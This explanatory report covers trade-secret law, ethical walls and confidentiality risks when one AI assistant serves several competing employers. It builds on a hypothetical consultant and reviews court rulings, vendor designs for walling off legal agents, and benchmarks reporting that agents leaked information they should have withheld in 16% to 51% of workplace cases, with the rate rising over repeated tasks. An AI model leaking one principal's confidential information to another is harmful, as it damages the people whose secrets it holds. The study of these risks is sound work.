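1. The Illinois trade secrets statute allowed courts to act against *threatened* misappropriation, so PepsiCo didn't have to wait for a leak.
2. Knowing secrets and taking a similar job with a competitor was not enough by itself. Two earlier employers had lost because they proved little more than that.
3. PepsiCo wanted to protect particular plans for the coming year, which are different from Redmond's general skill as a manager.
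4. His new job would involve him in decisions that those plans could affect. Unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on what he knew.
5. The trial judge didn't trust him to hold back. He had misled PepsiCo about the job offer, and the only practical check on his use of the secrets would have been his own word.

The court therefore upheld an order that kept Redmond out of the job through May 1995, about five and a half months, and permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The fifth step was the weakest. The appeals judges admitted that Redmond's behaviour might have been a negotiating tactic, but they deferred to the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses. They also said the objections to the order would have been stronger if it had kept him out of the job permanently.

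California rejects the doctrine, though the judges in Schlage's case found its facts hard to distinguish from PepsiCo's. Whyte had moved to an almost identical job at a fierce competitor, and when the trial court ordered him to return Schlage's information, he handed over a bag of shredded documents and 16 destroyed disks. But he had never agreed not to work for a competitor, so applying the doctrine would have given Schlage a restriction that it hadn't paid for and that Whyte had no chance to negotiate. In 2002, the court found that most other jurisdictions that had considered the doctrine accepted some form of it, but a growing minority did not.

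The federal Act takes a middle position. It lets a judge act against threatened misappropriation but not stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of a threat, "not merely on the information the person knows". Courts disagree about how much of the doctrine remains under the Act. National Law Review cites federal courts in Illinois and the Third Circuit that still allow such claims, while Chambers describes a Delaware federal court that dismissed one because the employer wanted only an injunction.

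Alder would find it harder to use this argument against Mara than PepsiCo did against Redmond. Alder hired her knowing she had other clients, and it could have asked her not to advise other packaging makers. A judge who accepted the doctrine might still bar her from working on Birch's spring forecast until March, since the ban would cover one task for one client and the secret soon expires.

### An assistant can forget, within limits

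No court appears to have ruled on an assistant that serves two employers at once, so any answer has to extend rulings about people. The order against Redmond rested on findings that he couldn't keep PepsiCo's plans out of his decisions and that nobody else could check whether he had.

Both points are weaker for an assistant if Mara sets it up carefully. She can list its saved notes, delete the one about Alder's price cut, and start a conversation that contains only Birch's records. The forecast should then be about 100,000 units, and someone with the same records can rerun it to check.

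If she leaves the shared memory on, however, the argument applies more strongly to the assistant than it did to Redmond. He might have forgotten some prices or tried to ignore them, but the assistant keeps the exact figures and searches its memory for facts that could improve its answer.

Deletion may also be incomplete because, as Jarin and colleagues found, assistants can keep more than they show their users. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable argue that there is usually no reliable way to withdraw information from an AI system. Their argument is strongest for secrets used to train a model, because developers can't easily isolate one company's data there. A saved note is easier to delete, but an agent may also keep logs, summaries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent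 pieces of text.

Deleting the note also doesn't undo work the assistant has already done. If Birch's production schedule relies on the 92,000 forecast, the schedule stays the same. Pierce and Phemester compare this with *Waymo v. Uber*, where the court was concerned that one company's self-driving car designs had already influenced another's engineering. Mara also remembers the plan, so removing it from the assistant doesn't prevent her from adjusting the forecast by hand.

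The remedy changes most when an assistant holds the information. California objects to the inevitable disclosure doctrine because it keeps people out of jobs, but an order to remove Alder's notes from the assistant would leave Mara free to work for Birch. The federal Act already allows judges to require "affirmative actions" to protect a secret, so if Alder could prove actual or threatened misappropriation, a judge could order the notes removed without accepting the doctrine.

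Once Mara can reasonably expect a lawsuit, she has a duty to preserve relevant records, including AI chats and saved notes. Akerman, a law firm, advises employers to check whether this duty applies before telling workers to delete AI material. It would be safer for Mara to have a lawyer keep a copy of her notes before she removes them from the assistant.

### Is giving a secret to an assistant a disclosure?

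Even if the assistant passes nothing on to Birch, Alder could object that Mara disclosed its plan by giving it to the assistant, because the company that runs the assistant also received it. Two US rulings from early 2026 are relevant, though neither involved an employer's secret.

In the first, *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Trinidad represented herself and claimed that OpenAI had stolen AI frameworks she had developed with ChatGPT. The judge dismissed her case for good on 5 January 2026. The trade secret claim failed because she hadn't alleged any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret and, by using ChatGPT, had shared them with a company that had no duty to protect them. OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of ChatGPT's output, but that didn't help her, because a person can own an idea that is no longer secret.

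The second ruling was about attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, though his lawyers hadn't told him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that privilege didn't protect them because Claude isn't a lawyer, Heppner wasn't using it to get legal advice from his lawyers, and the exchanges weren't confidential. On the last point, the judge relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on users' chats and disclose data to third parties.

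Some commentators had compared Claude to a cloud word processor, but Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He also said Heppner's chats weren't like private notes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared their contents with a third party. In a footnote, Rakoff added that Heppner had waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by entering it into Claude.

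The *Heppner* ruling does not mean that every use of AI destroys privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises that reading, and Rakoff left open whether Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. A federal court in Michigan reached a different result on work product, the separate protection for material prepared for litigation. According to Skadden, the court held that a litigant without a lawyer had not lost this protection by using ChatGPT, because waiving it usually requires disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

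Sheppard Mullin's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) infers from Heppner's case that a company risks losing a trade secret when an employee enters it into a public AI tool. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) compares entering a secret without safeguards to disclosing it to the whole world. Both are predictions about how courts will extend the rulings. Trinidad gave away her own ideas and alleged no precautions, whereas Alder has a signed agreement and may not know that Mara uses an assistant. It would be odd if Mara could destroy Alder's rights just by breaking her promise. But Alder's position would be weaker if it knew that its advisers used consumer AI accounts and Alder did nothing about it.

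The type of account probably matters too. Sharing a secret with a supplier under a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't end its protection, and some business plans for AI assistants come with similar terms. According to IPWatchdog, the question is still open, but a court could accept such a plan as a reasonable measure to protect a secret, though probably not as the only one.

Even if Alder's plan is still a trade secret, Mara may have broken her contract. Redmond's agreement with PepsiCo barred disclosure to anyone except PepsiCo's officers and employees. If Mara's agreement with Alder has similar wording, giving the plan to an outside AI provider could breach it, whatever type of account she used. The simplest solution is to ask Alder for permission to use a named assistant.

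Mara's chats with her assistant could also become evidence. Skadden describes a Delaware case where a chief executive asked a chatbot how to avoid a payment of up to $250 million, and the court quoted those conversations in ruling against him. If Alder sued Mara and demanded her assistant's records, those records might include confidential information about Birch and Cedar. A court order can limit who sees such material, but Mara's lawyers would still have to sort through it, which would be much easier if each employer's records were separate.

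### When the assistant moves to a new job

Workers can now take an assistant's memory with them when they change jobs. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers note that many AI platforms let users export their history and context to another account, citing instructions from PCMag for moving a memory from ChatGPT to Claude and from Google for moving one to Gemini. If the memory came from work, the export may contain summaries of a former employer's secrets without the original files that a conventional search would find.

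Suppose Mara stops working for Birch. She can plainly keep the note in her assistant's memory that says "use short tables in board papers", but not the one that lists Birch's current order volumes. A third note says that a packaging maker loses 0.8% of its volume for every 1% that a rival cuts its prices. That figure came from Birch's own sales records, though it looks like general expertise. After years in the industry, Mara might remember only that customers are fairly sensitive to price, but her assistant's memory holds the exact figure.

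Akerman's lawyers expect courts to ask whether an AI summary derives from protected information, even if it shares no wording with the original. Courts haven't yet decided whether making such a summary is misappropriation. The firm also considers the law largely unsettled on what departing workers may take when an AI tool has mixed their own skill with company information. A test based on derivation would stop the 0.8 figure from going to another employer, which seems right for a precise number from Birch's records. But nearly everything a worker learns derives from some employer, so courts would still need to let workers take their general skill with them.

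Some employers have started adding contract clauses on personal AI accounts and memory export, and some platforms let administrators disable exports. Akerman suggests that employers ask departing workers to certify that they haven't exported memories containing company information or kept AI summaries of it. Mara couldn't honestly sign that certification for Birch without first checking her assistant's memory. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers add that an export shortly before someone resigns can be evidence of wilful misappropriation. If the misappropriation was also malicious, a court can award additional damages of up to twice the actual damages.

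The new employer is also at risk, though it isn't automatically responsible for what a recruit brings. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after several employees moved there. Two of them had admitted to keeping xAI work chats on personal devices, according to Courthouse News. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. She thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees but hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself misappropriated anything.

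She dismissed the amended complaint in June, this time without permission to try again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported her holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes that OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, and that Apple filed its own suit against OpenAI in July.

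An employer that invites recruits to import their AI memories would have a weaker defence than OpenAI had. A recruit can discuss past work in general terms, but a memory file may contain exact prices, and the employer's systems would then hold and search that file. If the employer had reason to know that the file contained a rival's trade secrets, the import itself could count as misappropriation. Employers already ask new staff not to bring confidential documents from their last job, and they could ask the same about an assistant's memory.

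## How do law firms, banks and consultancies keep clients apart, and can an AI agent be screened?

A law firm that hires a lawyer from the other side of a case can't erase the secrets the lawyer knows, so it keeps the lawyer away from the case. Lawyers call this a screen or an ethical wall. It is one kind of information barrier, which is any arrangement that stops information in one part of an organisation from reaching another.

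### How an ethical wall works

Before a firm accepts new work, its staff run a conflict check, searching a database of everyone the firm has acted for to find the new client, its opponents and related companies. Under Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7*, the lawyer then decides whether a conflict exists and whether consent could cure it. If it could, the lawyer asks the affected clients for consent in writing.

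A conflict check depends on the firm's client database. An English judgment published by the National Archives describes a team of arbitration lawyers who moved to the London offices of a firm called LLGM. The lawyers had looked for conflicts in advance, but LLGM's system missed a former client, CAIB, which the firm had advised on Russian investments in the late 1990s. CAIB objected when it heard about the move.

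To screen a lawyer from a matter (a single case or deal), the firm draws up an access list for the matter and locks that lawyer out of the files. North Carolina State Bar's *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening* says the firm should also forbid colleagues to discuss the matter with the screened lawyer and remind everyone of the screen from time to time. California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2023) mentions physical separation, penalties for violations and monitoring as further signs that a screen works.

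The firm sends the former client a written notice describing the screen. In North Carolina, it should do this before any confidential information leaks, even by accident. The firm also keeps records because it may have to prove in court years later who was screened and when the screen began.

### When a screen is enough and when only consent will do

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adapt. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a training pack for company lawyers, reprints them. The preamble to the rules justifies confidentiality on the grounds that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to obey the law, if they know their conversations will stay private.

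Five rules matter here:

- **Rule 1.6** requires lawyers to keep client information confidential. The version published by North Dakota Courts also requires reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure.
- **Rule 1.7** covers conflicts between current clients.
- **Rule 1.8(b)** restricts using a client's information to that client's disadvantage, so it covers use without disclosure.
- **Rule 1.9** stops a lawyer from switching sides against a former client in the same or a closely related matter without consent. It also restricts using the former client's information against it.
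- **Rule 1.10** extends one lawyer's conflict to the whole firm, which lawyers call imputation.

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a conflict exists if acting for one client is directly adverse to another, or if duties to one would probably materially limit the work for the other. The lawyer can then continue only if each affected client gives informed written consent and the lawyer reasonably believes that both will get competent work. Even then, the lawyer can't represent both sides of the same lawsuit. According to comments in the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.10*, some conflicts are too severe for consent to resolve.

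The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023) makes an exception for screened lawyers who bring a conflict from an earlier firm. The new firm must screen the lawyer in time, pay them no part of the fee from the matter and promptly notify the former client. If the former client asks, the lawyer and a partner must certify that they are following the procedures. California is stricter. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical Walls Are Not a Panacea for Imputation of Conflicts* explains that a screen doesn't help there if the lawyer substantially participated in the earlier matter.

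| Situation | Is a screen enough under the ABA rules? | What else could cure it |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer has two current clients whose interests conflict | No | Written consent from both, unless the conflict is too severe |
| Two lawyers at one firm have current clients whose interests conflict | No | The same |
| A lawyer arrives from a firm where they acted for the other side | Yes, with notice and no share of the fee | The former client's consent |
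| A firm wants to act against its own former client in a related matter | No | The former client's consent |

Mara isn't a lawyer, but she is in the same position as a lawyer with two current clients. Commercial rivalry alone doesn't normally create a conflict under Rule 1.7, and she could check margins for both Alder and Birch all year without one. The spring forecast does create a conflict, which a screen can't remove, because her duty to Alder prevents her from giving Birch the best number she could produce.

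### Why KPMG's wall failed

The leading English case on information barriers involved accountants. KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's reserves, since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998 it also worked on a large lawsuit for Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the Sultan's youngest brother and for many years the agency's chairman. The House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998) records that 168 KPMG staff worked on the prince's assignments. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it.

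The prince then fell from favour. In July 1998 the agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds, some of which might have gone to him. KPMG neither told him nor asked for his consent.

KPMG put up a careful barrier. Staff could join the new project only after confirming that they had none of the prince's confidential information, though 11 of the 50 or so had done some work for him. The London team worked in a separate building. KPMG used separate servers for the new project, deleted the old project's electronic files and left the paper records with its solicitors. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project and contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, but they couldn't trace another 23, who had left the firm.

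The House of Lords still barred KPMG from the new project but let it remain the agency's auditor. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, set out a two-stage test. The former client must first show that the firm holds his confidential information and that it may be relevant to work for someone with an opposing interest. The firm must then show that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people doing that work. He said the risk must not be "fanciful or theoretical", but *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* also quotes his remark that it "need not be substantial".

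A Canadian judge had asked whether a firm had taken "all reasonable measures". Lord Millett replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so a firm fails the test if its measures don't work, however hard it tried. The ABA's definition of a screen, which CNA reproduces, is less strict and requires procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances".

KPMG failed the test largely because of how its staff worked. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), whose title uses an older name for information barriers, quotes Lord Millett's contrast between permanent barriers separating a financial firm's departments and the barriers KPMG had set up for the occasion within a single department. People joined the two projects from other work and returned to it afterwards, so someone could easily let a detail slip. According to Accountancy Age's *KPMG loses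 High Court fight*, the trial judge had accepted that KPMG took all the steps one would expect, but he thought staff were bound to remember details and talk informally.

A court can still accept a wall that was set up late. About three months after that ruling, the High Court decided *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The accountants Robson Rhodes were helping 659 investors at the Lloyd's insurance market sue their auditors, PKF, when Robson Rhodes announced that it was merging with PKF. One of the investors objected that even "an innocent answer, or a silence" from their accountants could reveal something useful to PKF. Mara's assistant creates the same risk when it declines a request from Birch.

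Mr Justice Laddie read Lord Millett as meaning only that established walls are more likely to work. He let the merger proceed, but the three accountants who still worked at the firm and knew the investors' case couldn't share premises or have professional contact with the PKF staff involved, though they could still meet them at a Christmas party. The firm also had to delete its electronic records, apart from one copy held by its solicitors. The investors could send an independent auditor to inspect the firm's computers, and the firm would pay if it hadn't complied.

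Small firms can build effective walls as well. In *Glencairn v PS Inc* (Court of Appeal, 2020), a glassmaker tried to stop the law firm Virtuoso from defending a company the glassmaker was suing, because Virtuoso had just negotiated a confidential settlement with the glassmaker for another client. Virtuoso's teams for the two clients were in Leeds and London, and only three lawyers could open the earlier files. The glassmaker lost, according to Legal Futures' *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*. Virtuoso had never acted for the glassmaker itself, so the courts didn't apply the full test from the KPMG case.

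### Banks and consultancies

US law requires securities firms to have barriers in place before any conflict arises. Under section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, quoted by Corporate Counsel Business Journal, brokers and dealers must "establish, maintain and enforce" written policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of material non-public information. For instance, a bank's adviser on a takeover shouldn't be able to tell the bank's traders about it.

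*Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2023) lists the minimum elements of an effective barrier. Besides written policies, a firm needs wall-crossing procedures, which control how it brings someone over the barrier when a deal requires their expertise. It also needs a restricted list of securities that staff may not freely trade or recommend, and a watch list of securities that compliance staff monitor. Firms keep the watch list confidential, because traders would infer from a sudden ban on trading a company's shares that something was happening.

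Written policies don't help much if nobody can enforce them. Christine Day describes the brokerage Sidoti, whose chief executive had conflicting roles in research, investment banking and advising a fund. After the Securities and Exchange Commission raised concerns, the firm separated its divisions, monitored email and barred employees from taking part in both research and sales calls. The procedures weren't reasonably designed to enforce the barriers, so Sidoti had violated section 15(g). Separating the divisions probably couldn't have solved the problem, because the chief executive had a role in each.

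The best-known failure in consulting also involved someone with two roles. Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, advised the Australian Treasury under confidentiality agreements on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. The Tax Practitioners Board found that he had shared confidential Treasury information with colleagues, and that PwC had failed to manage its conflicts of interest properly. The Board ended Collins's registration as a tax agent and barred him from reapplying for two years. In June 2023 a Senate committee concluded that PwC staff had planned to make money from the information. Even with an ethical wall between PwC's departments, Collins would still have known the information, and he chose to share it.

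### Mara is on both sides of the wall

A wall between two clients separates the people who work for each. If Mara worked at a large firm, a colleague who had never seen Alder's plan could prepare Birch's forecast. But Mara works alone, so she has no colleague to give it to.

In the glassmaker's case, the Court of Appeal discussed an earlier dispute much closer to hers. A solicitor had settled a claim against IBM over faulty chipsets on confidential terms, then acted for another company, Adex, in a similar claim. The judge accepted that the solicitor couldn't put IBM's earlier terms out of his mind in any negotiations, and decided that he should stop acting. The judge might have let others at the solicitor's firm continue behind a barrier. English courts have since called this a rare case, and they usually trust solicitors not to misuse what they learn from an opponent's documents.

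Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* examines advisers who hold two clients' secrets. In its main example, an estate agent in Bermuda sold two neighbouring properties to the same buyer, H. Ross Perot. The agent never told one seller that Perot was also buying next door, though knowing this might have helped the seller get a higher price. On final appeal, the Privy Council sided with the agent because sellers know that estate agents act for competing sellers, and so must accept that the agent will keep each one's information confidential.

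By the same reasoning, Birch can't complain if Mara gives it a forecast of 100,000 units and leaves out Alder's price cut. But the article points out that Birch can't give fully informed consent to her silence, because it knows she has other clients but doesn't know what she is holding back.

In another case in the article, a law firm knew from acting for a Mr Sharif that he had been slow to pay his bills. It then acted for a lender to a company he controlled. The judge held that the firm didn't have to tell the lender what it knew, but had been negligent not to search for bankruptcy proceedings against him, because its confidential knowledge should have prompted a search. On that approach, Mara might have to make Birch's forecast more cautious without explaining why. The article convincingly objects that information belonging to one client shouldn't serve another, least of all against the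 first client's interests.

The older remedies for someone in Mara's position are consent, recusal and refusing the work. The UK Supreme Court treats it as settled that an agent who owes duties of loyalty to two principals whose interests may conflict needs the informed consent of both. Both companies have given Mara general consent, but that doesn't let her use Alder's price plan for Birch.

Recusal means withdrawing from one decision while keeping the rest of the job. A director who also sits on a supplier's board leaves the room when the supplier's contract comes up. The Robson Rhodes accountants similarly promised to stay out of any meeting about the investors' case. Mara could ask Birch to get its spring forecast from someone else. Birch might wonder why, but it would learn less than from the forecast of 92,000.

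If neither consent nor recusal is enough, she has to turn down the client. Lord Hope, another judge in the KPMG case, stressed that the adviser chooses whether to take on new work, while the former client bears the damage from a leak that may be almost impossible to trace.

### What an assistant can copy, and what only software can do

An assistant can't consent on Alder's behalf, but it can check whether a consent Alder has signed covers the task. It can also recuse itself by declining the forecast, but it must not reveal why. Mara still decides whether to turn down Birch as a client.

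Unlike a person, the assistant can do Birch's forecast with no memory of Alder. That would give Mara something like the uninformed colleague she lacks. The objection to Adex's solicitor wouldn't apply, because the assistant would have no information about Alder to disregard.

An AI assistant could also provide better evidence that information was kept separate. KPMG relied on sworn statements from staff about what they remembered and whom they had talked to. If Mara's software keeps a complete log, anyone with permission can see which files the assistant used.

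But a fresh start isn't a wall by itself. If the assistant can still search Mara's whole mailbox, it may find Alder's January email within seconds. The log also has a gap, because it would show no Alder file if Mara, who still remembers the plan, told the assistant to "be more cautious about March".

Forgetting also can't cure a conflict of loyalty. The article on the estate agent quotes Lord Millett's view that the bar on acting for and against the same client at once "has nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information". If Birch asks Mara to plan a campaign to win Alder's largest customers, she is helping one client against another. Using an assistant with no memory of Alder wouldn't remove the conflict, because the assistant would still be working for Mara.

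### Walls for legal agents

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, has proposed adapting ethical walls to agents. *Long Horizon Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) explains why the company thinks existing walls are inadequate. They control which documents a person can open, but an agent asked to review one contract might choose on its own to read 50 documents, and one of them could be misfiled. In Pereyra's view, a breach occurs as soon as the agent reads the misfiled document, even if no lawyer ever sees the result.

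Long-running agents also retain information from earlier work and could carry it into a matter on the other side of a wall. They are also harder to supervise than a junior lawyer, who may review 30 to 50 documents a day. An agent can process hundreds in minutes, too many for anyone to check each one.

Pereyra's design has four parts:

1. **One matter per task.** The agent can reach only the files, conversations and past work that belong to the matter it is working on.
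2. **Deny access when unsure.** If the software can't confirm that a document belongs to the matter, the agent skips it and reports the gap. Pereyra accepts that the work may then be less complete.
3. **Inherit existing walls.** The agent's software takes its restrictions from the firm's conflict and document systems, so nobody has to maintain a second list.
4. **Log every retrieval.** The record covers each document and each context window, in enough detail to show a court that the agent stayed on its side.

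Harvey has built part of this with Intapp, whose software manages ethical walls for more than 70 of the 100 largest US law firms. *Harvey Inks Deal To Integrate Privilege Protection Into AI* (Millis, 2026) reports that the two companies signed a deal in February 2026. The product was generally available by July. When a firm changes a wall in Intapp's system, Harvey copies the change, blocks anything it can't confirm and logs each access attempt (Harvey, 2026). The July announcement lists chat threads, document stores and shared workspaces among the places where the walls apply. It doesn't mention an agent's memory, which Pereyra had identified as a risk in March.

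In Intapp's example of a leak that the product should stop, a lawyer pulls a matter's documents into a shared AI workspace and invites a colleague whom the firm has screened from that matter. The document system doesn't detect the sharing, so its wall doesn't block it. iManage, which sells document systems to law firms, describes the same gap in *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* and adds that human approval is a weak safeguard. In its example, an agent puts the wrong file in a signature package, a busy lawyer approves it after a quick look, and the file goes to the other side.

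iManage also reports that 36% of organisations piloting AI have already had a data leak or compliance problem. That figure combines leaks with other failures, so it can't show how often information crosses a wall.

All three companies sell products in this market and benefit if law firms worry about the problem. Harvey's and Intapp's announcements describe what the software should do but report no trial in which someone tried to get an agent past a wall. An independent test would need to include misfiled documents, shared workspaces and memories from earlier matters.

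In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee warned in Formal Opinion 512 that an AI tool that learns from what lawyers type could reveal one client's information to colleagues whom an ethical wall should keep from seeing it. The opinion came out before these products and doesn't approve a particular design.

### No list of walls covers Alder, Birch and Cedar

Harvey's design depends on what a large law firm already has: a complete list of its clients, documents filed under matter numbers, compliance staff who can see both sides of every wall, and the power to discipline a lawyer who ignores one. When Intapp's system records a wall between two matters, an AI tool only needs to follow it. Pereyra warns that software can't enforce walls that exist only in spreadsheets or emails.

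No one has that overview of Mara's clients. Alder can list which of its own staff may read the price plan, but it can't list Birch's spring forecast because it doesn't know the forecast exists. Cedar's list covers its patients' records and has nothing about packaging. Combining the three lists could itself leak secrets, because Birch could learn from an entry such as "Alder: March price change, restricted" that Alder plans to change its prices in March.

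Inheriting permissions doesn't help either. iManage notes that most agents today inherit the access rights of whoever starts them. In a law firm, those rights already reflect the firm's walls, but Mara's own rights cover all three clients' files.

She could still copy much of the design on a small scale. She could treat each client as a separate matter, let the assistant open only one at a time, and have it skip any file without a clear owner. A spreadsheet called "packaging margins v3" would then stay out of Birch's forecast until she had checked where it came from. The Brewer-Nash model, a formal version of such walls, automatically blocks anyone who has opened one company's files from opening a rival's.

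Mara's clients would have to take her word that she had done all this. Alder would want to see the log for Birch's forecast to confirm that none of Alder's files were used, but showing Alder the log would reveal the names of Birch's files. As the order in the Robson Rhodes case suggests, an independent auditor could inspect the assistant's settings and logs and tell each client only whether its own information had stayed in place. An inspection might cost more than the forecast, and Mara and her clients would still have to agree on who pays for it.

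## How often do AI agents disclose what they should hold back?

Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant like Mara's carries one employer's information to another. In the closest test, agents working inside a single company disclosed something they should have withheld in 16% to 51% of cases. Other tests, which use a private person's memories, suggest that the risk grows the longer someone uses the same assistant.

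### A test with workplace messages

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 125 office tasks in which an employee asks the agent to send someone a message. In one, a manager wants to send an engineer a summary of the quality problems in his recent code. The agent searches simulated email, chat and documents. In the standard version, these contain four items that the message needs and four on the same subject that the recipient shouldn't see, such as the manager's thoughts about delaying the engineer's promotion. The same search can return both kinds, and a sensitive item may be in the middle of an otherwise harmless meeting transcript.

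GPT-5.2 generated most of this material and also judged the results. Three office workers checked a sample of 25 cases without seeing GPT-5.2's labels, and their judgments of which items were appropriate to share matched those labels 82.5% to 95% of the time. Fu and colleagues then ran nine models and calculated three rates for each.

| Model | Cases with at least one leak | Sensitive items leaked | Needed items conveyed |
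|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 (Grok-4 in the paper's appendix) | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out almost half of what the messages needed. Across all models and types of recipient, including more of the needed information went with more leakage (r = 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Fu and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between usefulness and privacy.

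However, most of that correlation comes from the two DeepSeek models, which conveyed little and leaked little. Without them, the correlation in the published rates falls to about 0.1. So among models that do the job well, some simply leak less than others. The evidence for a trade-off within a single model is better. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, the share of cases with a leak fell from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of needed items it conveyed also fell, from 93.0% to 81.0%.

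Leakage also depended on the recipient. Averaged over the nine models, the agents leaked 20% of the sensitive items in messages to a superior, 10% in messages to subordinates and 8% in messages to people outside the company. The messages to outsiders still conveyed 89% of what they needed to, about the same as those to superiors, so the agents leaked less to outsiders with little loss of necessary information. However, Grok-3 and Qwen-2.5 leaked something in 46% of their messages to outsiders.

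This is only partly reassuring for Mara. Birch is an outsider to Alder, but her assistant may not treat it that way, because Birch is also her client and its files are in the same account as Alder's. CI-Work has one employer per case, so it can't show whether an agent would treat a second employer as an outsider.

The rates are also slightly too low, because the judge missed some leaks. In the sample that people checked, it disagreed with the majority of them 43 times, and in 38 of those cases the people saw a leak that it had not counted. But the rates may be too high for ordinary work, because Fu and colleagues planted sensitive items in every case, and many real office messages involve none. Newer models have since replaced all nine that were tested. They may leak less, but greater capability doesn't guarantee it. Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger ones conveyed more and leaked more,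 perhaps because the smaller ones missed details buried in long documents.

### Leaks add up as the tasks accumulate

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests how models use a long memory of facts about one person. It has ten invented people, each with about 147 facts in nine areas, including health, finance and legal matters. Many of the facts follow from events in the person's life, such as a promotion or a partner's affair. Each person also has about 46 tasks, each with a recipient, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a bank loan.

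GPT-5 labeled each fact as one the task needs or one to leave out. It did this ten times in each of three roles, ranging from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone who hardly thinks about it. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels that all three roles agreed on. The test therefore covers clear violations and leaves out disputes like the one over Mara's spreadsheet.

The model under test receives all the facts at the start of its prompt, then writes a message. One message meant to explain a patient's symptoms to an emergency room also mentioned $1,200 in legal fees and a withheld bonus of $3,500.

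The main measure is the share of facts that a model reveals at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 wrote each message five times, the share reached 25.1%, because it leaked different facts on different attempts. With five attempts, the other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, though GPT-4o included only 44% of the facts its tasks needed.

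Some of this growth is simple arithmetic. If a fact has probability p of leaking in each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it leaks at least once in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and 40 tasks, that is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. An assistant that is unlikely to leak a secret in any one task can therefore be likely to leak it eventually. Alder's price plan only has to stay secret until March, which limits the chances to leak it, but Cedar's patient records have to stay confidential for years.

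The models usually picked the right area of a person's life but shared too much of it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed, but over five attempts it also revealed 14.3% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Mara's assistant would be prone to the same mistake, since Alder's prices and Birch's forecast are both commercial information about packaging.

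Models can also bring up memories in answers about unrelated subjects. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each with a short list of memories about the user that included facts from other parts of the user's life. A judge model scored how far the irrelevant memories had influenced each answer. The median model failed on 53% of the questions. In some of the worst cases, memories about education appeared in answers about health.

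The 53% rate is high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that favoured questions likely to make models fail. They then confirmed the failures on models that the search hadn't used. The rate therefore doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations, but it does show that a memory can enter an answer even when it is irrelevant. The answers in this test went only to the user, so nobody else learned anything. If Mara pasted such an answer into a report for Birch, the report would include the memory.

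### Why models share too much

One suspected cause is that models are trained to serve a single user. According to *It Takes Two* (2026), training a model to follow instructions makes it strongly inclined to satisfy the user's request, which encourages it to use any information it can reach. That does little harm when all the information belongs to the user. Mara's assistant can also reach information that belongs to a rival of the client it is working for, so it would need to behave differently. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment seems to have compared a model trained for a single user with one trained from the start to serve several principals.

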